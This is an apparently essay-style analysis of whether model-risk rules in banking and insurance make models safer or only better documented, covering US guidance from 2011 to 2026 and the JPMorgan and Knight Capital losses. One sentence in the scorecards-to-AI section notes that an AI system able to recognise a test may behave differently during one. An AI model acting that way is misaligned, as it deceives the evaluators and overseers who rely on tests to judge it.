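# Does regulating algorithms in finance and insurance make them safer, or only better documented?

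## The question, the terms and what would count as evidence

Banks, lenders and insurers use models to decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and how much money to hold against losses. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates for use in decisions. It can be a credit scorecard that a clerk could add up by hand or a machine-learning system with thousands of inputs. Public authorities have long expected financial firms to document their models, test them and explain some of the results to customers. Few other users of algorithms have worked under such rules for as long, so finance is one of the few fields where anyone can check what effect the rules had.

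"Safer" here means only fewer or smaller errors, losses or unlawful decisions. A model can be fully documented and still be inaccurate. A bank can hold a test report, a signed approval and complete meeting minutes for a model whose estimates are off by half, while a small lender runs an accurate model with no documentation. Documentation and accuracy may still go together on average, but that is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one rule to the next.

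### One bank and its models

Regulatory friction is the work, delay and outside scrutiny that rules add before or while a bank uses a model. Much of that work falls under model risk management, the bank's system for listing, testing, approving and monitoring its models. US authorities issued guidance on model risk management in 2011 and again in 2026. In validation, people independent of the developers check that a model is sound and works as intended. Outcomes analysis, or back-testing, compares what the model predicted with what then happened. A validator can read and comment on a model extensively without doing any back-testing.

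Most of these steps produce a compliance artifact, which is a document or record that the bank creates to satisfy a rule, such as a validation report or a certificate. The supervisor is the public authority that inspects the bank, and the examiner is the official who does the inspecting. A supervisory finding is a deficiency that an examiner records and tells the bank to correct.

Three quantities recur in the rules. The probability of default is a model's estimate of the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year. If the bank gives 1,000 borrowers a probability of 2% each, about 20 of them should default. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's assets scaled by estimated risk, and the bank's required capital is a percentage of them. A $1 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as $500,000, so under a capital requirement of 8% the bank must fund $40,000 of the loan with its shareholders'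 money. Where the rules let a bank use its own estimates, a lower probability of default usually means less capital, which gives the bank a motive to be optimistic. Value-at-risk is a threshold that trading losses should exceed only with a given probability. A one-day figure of $10 million at the 1% level means that the bank should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year, but it doesn't indicate how much more.

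A US lender that refuses a customer credit or worsens the terms must send an adverse-action notice stating the main reasons. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without enough justification. For example, a lender that required applicants to have lived at the same address for ten years might be accused of disparate impact if the requirement excluded far more applicants of one ethnic group and did little to predict repayment.

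### Three things friction can do

Friction may change the model or how the bank uses it. For example, a validator finds that the scorecard underestimates defaults among restaurants, and the bank refits it or stops using it for restaurants. Friction may instead change only the documentation. The validator records the weakness and a committee notes it, but the bank keeps using the scorecard unchanged. Friction may also move the activity elsewhere. The bank stops lending to restaurants because the approval process costs more than the loans earn, and an online lender under lighter rules takes the customers.

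All of these can happen at once under a single rule. They call for different responses but can look similar to a supervisor, because each leaves a bank with a tidy file and no restaurant problem on its list of open issues.

### Why files drift away from the work

The best-known account of this drift comes from the sociology of organizations. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many offices, procedures and professional roles because outsiders regard them as proper, and that adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. When the prescribed structure does not suit the job, as sometimes happens, following it exactly would be inefficient and measuring results closely would expose the mismatch. The organization therefore lets its actual work differ from its formal structure, which they called decoupling.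 Their examples were mostly schools and hospitals ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), and one symptom they described was that data on performance are no longer visible.

They did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff often work hard behind the official structure to get good results, and outside bodies such as accreditors and government agencies tend to accept credentials at face value because close inspection signals distrust. They also expected much less decoupling in organizations whose customers can easily judge the product than in those whose output is hard to appraise.

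Power (1999) made a related argument about auditing in *The Audit Society*: political demands for accountability have outrun what audits can deliver, and audits can have harmful side effects on the organizations that undergo them. In a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power looks to the audit trail to explain why audit practices keep spreading despite criticism from academics and practitioners. On this account, keeping an audit trail also shapes the habits of the people who keep it.

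After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, nearly all US companies adopted antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remained underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) attributes part of this gap to the breadth and ambiguity of the law, which left managers to decide what compliance meant. They often chose largely symbolic policies. Judges then took these policies as signs of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so the companies' idea of compliance became part of the law. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) describes the same process for grievance procedures and antiharassment policies.

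Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) provide some quantitative evidence for this in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*. They analyzed a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the first 35 years after the Act and found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied uncritically on the presence of such structures. This association does not establish that the reliance caused the wins, because a judge who already thinks the employer has the better case may cite the policy manual as an additional reason.

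Krawiec (2019), in *Let's Talk*, applied the argument to financial regulation and identified three conditions that favor symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and lawyers and other intermediaries who interpret the rules. Finance has many ambiguous laws and many lawyers, but its outcome measures vary widely. A trading desk learns its loss every evening and a lender learns within a year or so who defaulted, but an insurer gets no daily count of the customers it treated unfairly. If the theory is right, documentation should differ most from practice where outcomes are hardest to count. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, holds that managers' reworking of the law is not always detrimental, so this gap need not always do harm.

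### The case for making firms plan and test

Rules that require firms to examine themselves also have a serious defense. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguished three ways to regulate a firm. The authority can prescribe a technology, prescribe a result, or require the firm to study its own hazards, write procedures to control them and keep records. They called the third management-based regulation, and model risk management fits the description closely. They argued that this approach makes most sense where firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and where the authority cannot easily measure results. Firms know their own processes, and a duty to plan puts that knowledge to use.

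Whether requiring firms to plan works depends on their incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer set out in a small model. C is the cost of planning, and M is the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only after planning, so until then it can rely only on the expected value, E(M).

- If E(M) exceeds C and M turns out positive, the firm plans and acts without any rule.
- If E(M) is below C but M would be positive, a duty to plan is enough. Once the firm has looked, self-interest does the rest.
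- If E(M) exceeds C but M is negative, the firm plans and then shelves the plan, unless someone enforces it.
- If E(M) is below C and M is negative, the authority has to enforce both planning and action. Coglianese and Lazer thought this the most common case.

Enforcement can discourage firms from looking for problems, as Coglianese and Lazer illustrated with numbers. A firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million, so its expected gain is $100,000 and it will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a fix that benefits only the public, and the authority will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the firm expects to lose $100,000 and would rather not plan. A bank that expects to have to rebuild any model it finds faulty has the same reason to test less rigorously. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms may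 treat planning as a "paper exercise" for this reason.

Coglianese and Lazer's evidence from food safety shows that outcomes can improve even when documentation is poor. In the late 1990s, US meat and poultry plants became subject to rules requiring them to analyze their hazards and set controls. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet *Salmonella* in the department's own samples of meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60% from the baseline, depending on the product. They caution that a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the rules caused the improvement, since other things changed too.

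A stronger test came from pollution control. In the 1990s, fourteen states adopted laws that required plants to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants under those laws with plants elsewhere, using a sample of just over 31,000. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by 30% more than the others, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report on the grant that funded the work. The analysis controlled for differences between plants, for other regulation and for the environmental preferences of state residents. Massachusetts, which had such a law, did not require plants to carry out their plans, so some plants seem to have reduced releases just because they had to look for ways to do it.

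*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programs and how they designed them, and likewise found strong evidence that such programs can affect pollution. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such strategies can bring real gains, but not large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them. Even so, the pollution studies suggest that compulsory planning produces more than paperwork.

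### Telling the effects apart

To tell whether regulation improved a model or only its documentation, we need an outcome that someone measures independently of that documentation. The pollution studies don't quite have one, because plants report their own releases, and only for chemicals they use above a threshold. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it reports 495 pounds of one and drops just below the reporting threshold for the other. The official total falls from 1,000 pounds to 495, though the true total may be as high as 995. They estimated that this effect might account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. It affects Bennear's comparison between states less, because the federal threshold applied everywhere, but the comparison could still make the planning states look better than they were if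 planning led more plants to drop below the threshold. Finance often has better measures, because missed loan payments and trading losses happen regardless of what the validation report contains.

The second requirement is a comparison group. Toxic emissions in Massachusetts fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999, but this does not by itself show that the state's planning law worked, because many other New England states also beat the national average without comparable programs. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* treats credibly estimating what would have happened without a rule as the hardest part of evaluating it afterwards. This is a particular problem in lending, because defaults fall in a strong economy under almost any rule. Loans covered by a rule should therefore be compared with similar loans from lenders it did not cover.

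Even then, selection can mislead, because rules change who remains in the comparison. Stavins and Miller found that environmental regulation sped the spread of a cleaner technology in chlorine manufacturing by reducing demand for chlorine and so closing older plants, not by leading existing plants to convert. The average plant became cleaner without any individual plant having to improve. Similarly, a bank that drops its riskiest borrowers will report fewer defaults with the same model, and if those borrowers go to another lender, that lender will bear the losses.

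Finally, to interpret a count of errors, readers need to know how many decisions it covers and have some idea of how hard anyone looked for mistakes. For example, two hypothetical insurers might each recheck a random share of their claim decisions and report every mistake they find.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim decisions in a year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 1,000 |
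| Share of decisions rechecked | 20% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions reported | 100 | 20 |

Insurer A makes half as many mistakes as Insurer B but reports five times as many. The number of reported errors equals the number of decisions times the error rate times the share of errors detected, and the public usually sees only the reported number. If a new rule made Insurer B recheck 20% of its decisions, its reported errors would rise from 20 to 200, but its customers would notice no difference. An outsider can correct for this by checking the same number of randomly chosen decisions at each firm. A sample of 2,000 would turn up about 10 mistakes at Insurer A and 20 at Insurer B.

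### From scorecards to AI

Older statistical models are relevant to AI because regulating them poses much the same problem. The firm knows far more about its system than the authority does, systems differ widely, and outsiders struggle to measure the results that matter. Coglianese and Lazer recommended that regulators in this position make firms plan and test. Rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, also rely on developers' own tests and documents.

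The analogy is weakest on outcomes. A scorecard makes one kind of decision many thousands of times, and within a year or two the lender knows how many of its predictions were wrong. A general-purpose system does an open-ended range of tasks, and the harms that worry people most are rare or have never happened, so there are few harms to count and no obvious denominator for a failure rate. A scorecard also gives the same score whether or not a validator is watching, whereas a system that can recognize a test may behave differently during one.

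## US guidance on bank model risk, from 2011 to 2026

Three federal authorities supervise US banks alongside the states. The Federal Reserve is the central bank, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued guidance that shaped model risk management at US banks for the next fifteen years. Bankers usually call the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) by its number, SR 11-7. It applied to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to the bank's size and use of models, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017.

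The agencies defined a model broadly, as any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn inputs into a numerical estimate, even if the inputs are wholly expert judgment. They also said that harm could come either from errors in a model or from people misusing a sound model because they misunderstand its limits.

### A credit model under the 2011 guidance

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate how likely small businesses that apply for loans are to default. The bank lists it in an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. Listing the model does not change it, but a bank can hardly test a model it has lost track of.

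The developers document the model's purpose, the theory behind it, the quality of the data and the results of their own tests. The documentation should be detailed enough for someone who has never seen the model to understand how it works and where it may fail. Most of this work only produces a record, but the tests can also improve the model, because developers who find that it performs badly on unfamiliar loans can rebuild it before anyone else gets involved.

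Validators then review the model's conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design and the evidence for it. They should generally not use the model or have a stake in whether it passes. A validator might notice that the data only includes loans from years of steady growth, so the estimates will probably be too low in a recession. Validators also monitor the model after launch, in case the bank's customers, products or markets change. For example, the bank may have started using the model for much larger firms than it was tested on.

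As an example of outcomes analysis, suppose the bank made 5,000 loans with an average predicted default probability of 2%, which implies about 100 defaults in a year, and 160 borrowers defaulted. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the count by about 10 in either direction (the square root of 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), so it would be a very poor explanation for 60 extra defaults. But a weak economy hurts many firms at once, so the validator would want to know how other lenders' borrowers did in the same year. Even so, outcomes analysis is the step that most directly compares the model with events the bank does not control.

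Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model whose results consistently fell outside its thresholds, but the bank chose those thresholds itself. With an upper limit of 150 defaults, the result above would count against the model, but with a limit of 200 it would be recorded as satisfactory.

The agencies tried to give validators real power through a principle they called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. They wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Without influence, a validator who spots the recession problem can document it but can't delay the launch.

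The bank's own managers decide whether to approve the model and don't need outside permission, whereas European banks need a supervisor's permission for the credit models they use to calculate capital requirements. If the data are too thin for proper testing, senior managers should know this when they rely on the model, and they can restrict its use or add a safety margin to its estimates. The bank reviews the model at least once a year, and internal audit assesses whether the whole system of controls is effective. An auditor who confirms that validators finished on time and that managers closed every issue may still not know whether 2% was a good estimate.

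Examiners put outside pressure on banks. After a supervisory finding, a bank usually writes a plan to correct the problem, and supervisors approve the plan and track progress (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*). A bank that does not correct the problem in time may face a public enforcement action, limits on growth or dividends, or a fine. Because a missing validation report could lead to these penalties, a bank has a strong reason to produce one, but less reason to make it good. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both suffered heavy losses with required controls in place.

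### What changed in 2026

On April 17, 2026, all three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, covers the same stages in looser terms.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to size and complexity | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
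| Models | Any quantitative method that produces numerical estimates | "Complex" methods only, which leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Documentation | Enough for an outsider to understand the model | "Adequate" |
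| Validators | Generally staff with no role in developing or using the model | Rigor of the review matters more than the bank's organizational structure |

The guidance's paragraph on documentation is only two sentences long, but banks that follow the guidance will still write a good deal, because validators should document their assessment of a model's design. A smaller bank may also fall within the guidance if it relies heavily on complex models or does unusual business. Validation should generally come before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using a model earlier if it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use.

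The new definition is hard to apply to some credit-scoring methods. Suppose the bank turns its small-business model into a table of points that a loan officer can add up by hand. The arithmetic is simple, but statistical theory produced the points, so it is unclear whether the table counts as a "complex" method. The bank can no longer turn to the older guidance either, because the OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, along with its examiners' handbook on model risk.

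The narrower definition of model risk matters for borrowers too. If a lending model wrongly rejects a sound business, the owner bears most of the harm and the bank loses only a little interest income. Lending laws still protect the owner in some cases, but model risk management now focuses on financial consequences.

The most important change is probably in what examiners can do. The agencies wrote that failure to follow the 2026 guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but in a footnote they kept the power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So if an examiner discovers that nobody validated the small-business model, that is not by itself grounds for a finding. The examiner would have to argue that lending on an untested model was unsafe or unlawful, which is easier once the bank has lost money.

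The agencies cite their existing rules on supervisory guidance for this legal principle, so it was not new in 2026. But the tone changed considerably. The OCC (2011) called the earlier guidance "a clear statement of expectations" when announcing it.

The agencies kept, as advice, much of the guidance that can lead a bank to change a model. They kept outcomes analysis, with the same remedies for a model that performs badly. They also kept effective challenge, and wrote that challengers need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organization to bring about change. A bank that took these steps only to satisfy examiners now has less reason to continue, at least until something goes wrong, while one that already took them seriously has little reason to stop.

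### Generative and agentic AI

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies excluded both as "novel and rapidly evolving". A machine-learning model that estimates default risk remains covered if it is neither generative nor agentic. For anything outside the guidance, banks should rely on their general risk management.

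The OCC announced in April that the agencies would publish a request for information on model risk, and on AI in particular, "in the near future". As of early December 2026, there is no sign that they have done so. They had already asked similar questions in 2021, when five agencies issued the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered governance, risk management and controls. (The CFPB is the federal consumer finance regulator.)

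In the meantime, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), issued on November 4, 2026, gives the agency's examiners a framework for examining banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's term for AI, following a recent executive order, and does not imply systems smarter than people. The OCC disclosed that it used AI to help prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

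The framework has sixteen components, from cybersecurity to internal audit, and bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes what this could involve for an AI agent that reads small-business applications and sends out loan offers. The bank may document what the agent is allowed to do, which data it can use and when a person must review its work. A person might approve each offer before it goes out, or might only monitor the agent with the practical ability to stop it. The bank may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. All of this is optional, because the framework contains no supervisory expectations for banks and no enforceable standards.

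The OCC also told examiners that simple technology can be more dangerous than advanced technology. In its example, a rules-based agent with authority to initiate payments could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This is sensible, but the agencies' April guidance excludes software with fixed rules and no underlying theory from the definition of a model, so examiners would have to review the payment agent under the newer framework or under ordinary operational controls.

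*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state bank regulators had also published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the playbook may reach many small banks that the federal guidance mostly leaves out. It is too new to have a track record.

### Reasons for lighter guidance, and objections

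The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modeling as reasons for the revision. They argued mainly that the same model can pose different risks at two banks, and that a practice that suits one bank may be wasteful or ineffective at another. The OCC had already told small community banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require them to validate models every year, which suggests that some bankers or examiners had thought it did. For a bank with a few simple models, yearly validation may well have cost more than it could save. Coglianese and Lazer expected that firms in this situation would not plan without a rule.

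Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signaled that AI is progressing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but that banks must still deal with the risks. Detailed rules on AI agents might have been out of date within months, but a bank could need guidance most when a technology is new and it has little experience with it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* contains this complaint, especially about agentic AI, where bankers must work out many of the answers themselves.

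*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) takes a more relaxed view, arguing that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely, even without AI rules. Events partly support this. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that by October three leading US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models. The questions included whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

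An examiner can ask such questions without any guidance on AI, but critics have a stronger case on whether a bank has to act on an unsatisfactory answer. In October 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to drop new policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize a bank formally or to escalate a criticism. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, Warren warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. These policies are separate from the model guidance, but they weaken the safeguard it left in place. The agencies gave up criticizing banks for ignoring the guidance but kept their general power to act on unsafe practices, and the new policies make that power harder to use.

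State attorneys general have also objected. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), they want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal banking agencies, which left agentic AI out of their guidance.

### Evidence from losses and from supervision

A direct test of the 2011 guidance would compare banks that had to follow it with similar banks that did not. The FDIC did not adopt the guidance until 2017, so the banks it supervises might serve as the comparison group, but most of them are small, and the largest banks became subject to stress tests and other reforms during the same years. The closest evidence is indirect because it concerns bank supervision more broadly.

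In *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, Curti and Migueis tested what best predicts a bank's operational losses, which come from causes such as fraud, lawsuits, system failures and processing mistakes. They exclude ordinary losses from borrowers failing to repay loans. The data covered 300,549 losses of at least $20,000 each at 38 large US banking groups from 2000 to 2017, totaling more than $230 billion. About 78% of the total came from failures in how banks treated clients or designed products. A faulty model can contribute to such losses, but the data have no separate category for it.

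Curti and Migueis predicted each bank's total losses in the next quarter from its losses over the previous four, after allowing for the bank's size, profitability and capital, and for the state of the economy. A bank with 1% more loss events in the past year had 0.85% higher expected losses in the next quarter. The average size of past losses also helped predict future losses, but less than their number did. They think past losses reveal things that a bank's accounts don't, such as the quality of its controls and its appetite for risk.

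They then compared how well past losses and the number of open Federal Reserve findings on operational risk predicted the next quarter's losses. Their model explained 70.1% of the variation in those losses without either measure, 70.5% with the findings, 79.6% with the number and average size of past losses, and 79.8% with both. In the combined model, the findings' contribution was statistically significant but very small compared with that of past losses. An index of the quality of banks' risk management, built by other researchers, did not significantly predict losses in the smaller sample for which it was available.

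This finding counts against judging a bank's safety by its formal controls or its list of open issues. It is much weaker evidence that supervision fails. The same study found lower losses at banks that had spent longer under the Federal Reserve's annual review of large banks' capital plans, which involved closer supervision. That association may partly reflect the fading of losses from the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

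Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser examined the effect of supervision itself in a 2020 *Journal of Finance* study. Supervisors spend more time on risky banks, so comparing heavily supervised banks with others would be misleading. Hirtle and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose boundaries have hardly changed since 1913. Supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks, but the size of those banks varies widely. In late 2014 the largest banking group in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A $20 billion bank would therefore be among the largest in the St. Louis district but could receive far less attention in the New York district.

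Records of examiners' working hours from 2006 to 2014 confirmed the pattern. Banks in roughly the top five of their district received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and supervisory rating would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar ones elsewhere that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-ranked banks had 15 to 25% lower shares of non-performing loans, on which borrowers have fallen behind or stopped paying. They estimated that 20% more supervisory hours were associated with 9 to 10% less volatile earnings. By their measure of how close a bank is to default, this was equivalent to 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

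The design is much better than a plain comparison, but it is not an experiment. The top banks in a district may face weaker local competition or have more valuable businesses to protect, and the paper could not fully rule out such explanations. The comparison also excludes the very largest banks because no lower-ranked bank resembles them.

Hirtle and colleagues also cite a study by Rezende and Wu in which more frequent mandatory examinations were associated with higher profits and lower loan losses. In two other studies they cite, banks took more risk and earned less after a nearby supervisory office closed. *Bank Supervision*, a literature review by Hirtle and Kovner, concludes that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, but finds less agreement about its cost.

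Supervision can therefore reduce risk even if findings are poor predictors of losses, because the more effectively banks respond to findings, the less those findings will predict. For example, Bank A might have weak controls and be on course to lose $15 million next year, while Bank B is on course to lose $10 million. If an examiner records a finding at Bank A and the bank fixes enough of the problem to lose only $10 million, the finding has saved $5 million. But a researcher who compares the two banks will see the same losses with and without a finding, and may conclude that findings are uninformative.

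The two studies also measure supervision and its outcomes differently. The number of open findings is a crude measure because the typical bank in the operational-loss data had only one, and a missing signature counts the same as a dangerous trading system. Supervisory hours include meetings, questions and informal warnings that may never lead to a finding. For outcomes, one study used operational losses and the other mainly used loans and earnings.

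Neither result shows which part of supervision helps, and Hirtle and colleagues say their method cannot identify the specific actions that reduce risk. They suggest that examiners may give a bank's own risk managers more influence, which is close to what the 2011 guidance meant by effective challenge. If so, dropping the annual review of every model may do little harm, while limiting examiners' criticism may do more. They also suggest that supervisors' requests for information may lead banks to invest in better data and systems. In that case, some of the paperwork was useful, and banks with less of it may gradually learn less about their own risks.

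The 2026 guidance may eventually provide some evidence, if loan losses or model errors at banks just above the $30 billion line start to differ from those at banks just below it. The difference could be small, because banks on both sides can now ignore the guidance without being criticized for that alone.

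## JPMorgan, Knight Capital and Silicon Valley Bank: losses at firms with required controls

Studies of many banks can indicate whether supervision reduces risk on average, but not how a particular control fails. Official investigations of individual losses are better for this because investigators can read a firm's e-mails and approval papers and compare them with what its software did. JPMorgan and Knight Capital suffered losses in 2012, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Each firm had limits, reviews and sign-offs that covered the risk that caused its loss or failure.

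### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its traders in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. The traders increased the net amount of debt these contracts covered from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the report of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put the eventual loss at $6.2 billion or more.

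The bank measured the office's risk by one-day value-at-risk at the 5% level, the daily loss it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 20. The limit was $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank. In January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed both figures over their limits. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. They expected a new model to bring the figure down soon, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), slides from the bank's internal inquiry.

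When the office switched to the new model in late January, its value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million in a day, although the traders had not halved their positions. The lower figure left them room to increase those positions, and they bought more.

Staff in the office had a respectable reason for changing the model, since they thought the old one overstated their risk. The bank also had an independent Model Review Group, as the previous year's US guidance on model risk recommended. According to the bank's management task force, which reported in January 2013, the model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The reviewers considered this error-prone but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it did not do. They also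 accepted very limited back-testing, partly because the office lacked the historical data on its positions for a longer test.

One of the spreadsheets contained an error that a longer test might have exposed. The developer meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the formula divided by their sum. Because the sum is twice the average, the formula halved every change it calculated and made the market look half as volatile. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, would come out as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force could not tell how much this lowered the total, because it was unsure whether the error affected every instrument.

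In April the bank reported that the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it replaced the new model with the old one and corrected the figure to $129 million.

The Model Review Group could have refused to approve the model until the office automated the spreadsheets, but the task force found some evidence that the group had hurried because of the breached limit. The office's risk managers had other warnings. According to the Senate subcommittee, the office exceeded its risk limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times from January to April. A separate measure, which the bank calculated for new capital rules, indicated by early March that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The bank's routine reports to the OCC also mentioned the breaches and the new model,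 and the subcommittee criticized the agency for not following up.

An accurate value-at-risk model might not have prevented the loss. The executives had already raised the limit once and could have raised it again. A figure of $129 million covered only a single day, so it would not have predicted a loss of $6.2 billion. But the inaccurate model's lower figure meant that nobody had to argue about whether the portfolio was too big.

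The task force was investigating its own employer. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the task force's report, acknowledges in a footnote that regulators and others might see the facts differently. The Senate subcommittee was much harsher about the bank's conduct, but the two reports largely agree about the model. A committee of the bank's board also reviewed the task force's work and endorsed its substance. The committee recommended that directors receive more systematic reports on model approvals and on responses to breached limits, and that the board tell managers clearly how much standing and independence it expected risk staff to have. The board cut Dimon's pay for the year from $23 million to $11.5 million.

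### Knight Capital and the market access rule

JPMorgan's limit relied on people to notice a breach and decide what to do about it. Trading software can send thousands of orders before anyone reads the first alert, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block erroneous orders before they reach the market, along with orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit.

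This calls for a hard block, meaning software that rejects an order whatever the trader thinks of it, rather than a warning that leaves the decision to a person. The rule also requires a broker to keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Most of the rule took effect in July 2011, and the rest that November.

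Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened at Knight on August 1, 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The trouble began in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg without it.

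In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. Reusing the switch was safe only if Power Peg had been removed. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

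Between about 8:01 a.m. on August 1 and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which had no counter and so kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. It turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had unintentionally sold another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

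Staff tried to fix the problem while SMARS was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight did have controls, but none of them could stop these orders.

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached SMARS | SMARS created the excess orders afterwards, and nothing compared what came out with what had gone in |
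| Cap on how far an order's price could stray from the market | Did not cover orders that customers had placed before the opening, as these had |
| $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected | No automatic connection to trading |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | Updated only after trades, sent no alerts, did not display the limits and ran late on busy days |

Senior staff saw the positions growing on screen soon after the market opened. But they could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from, because the account held trades from several sources.

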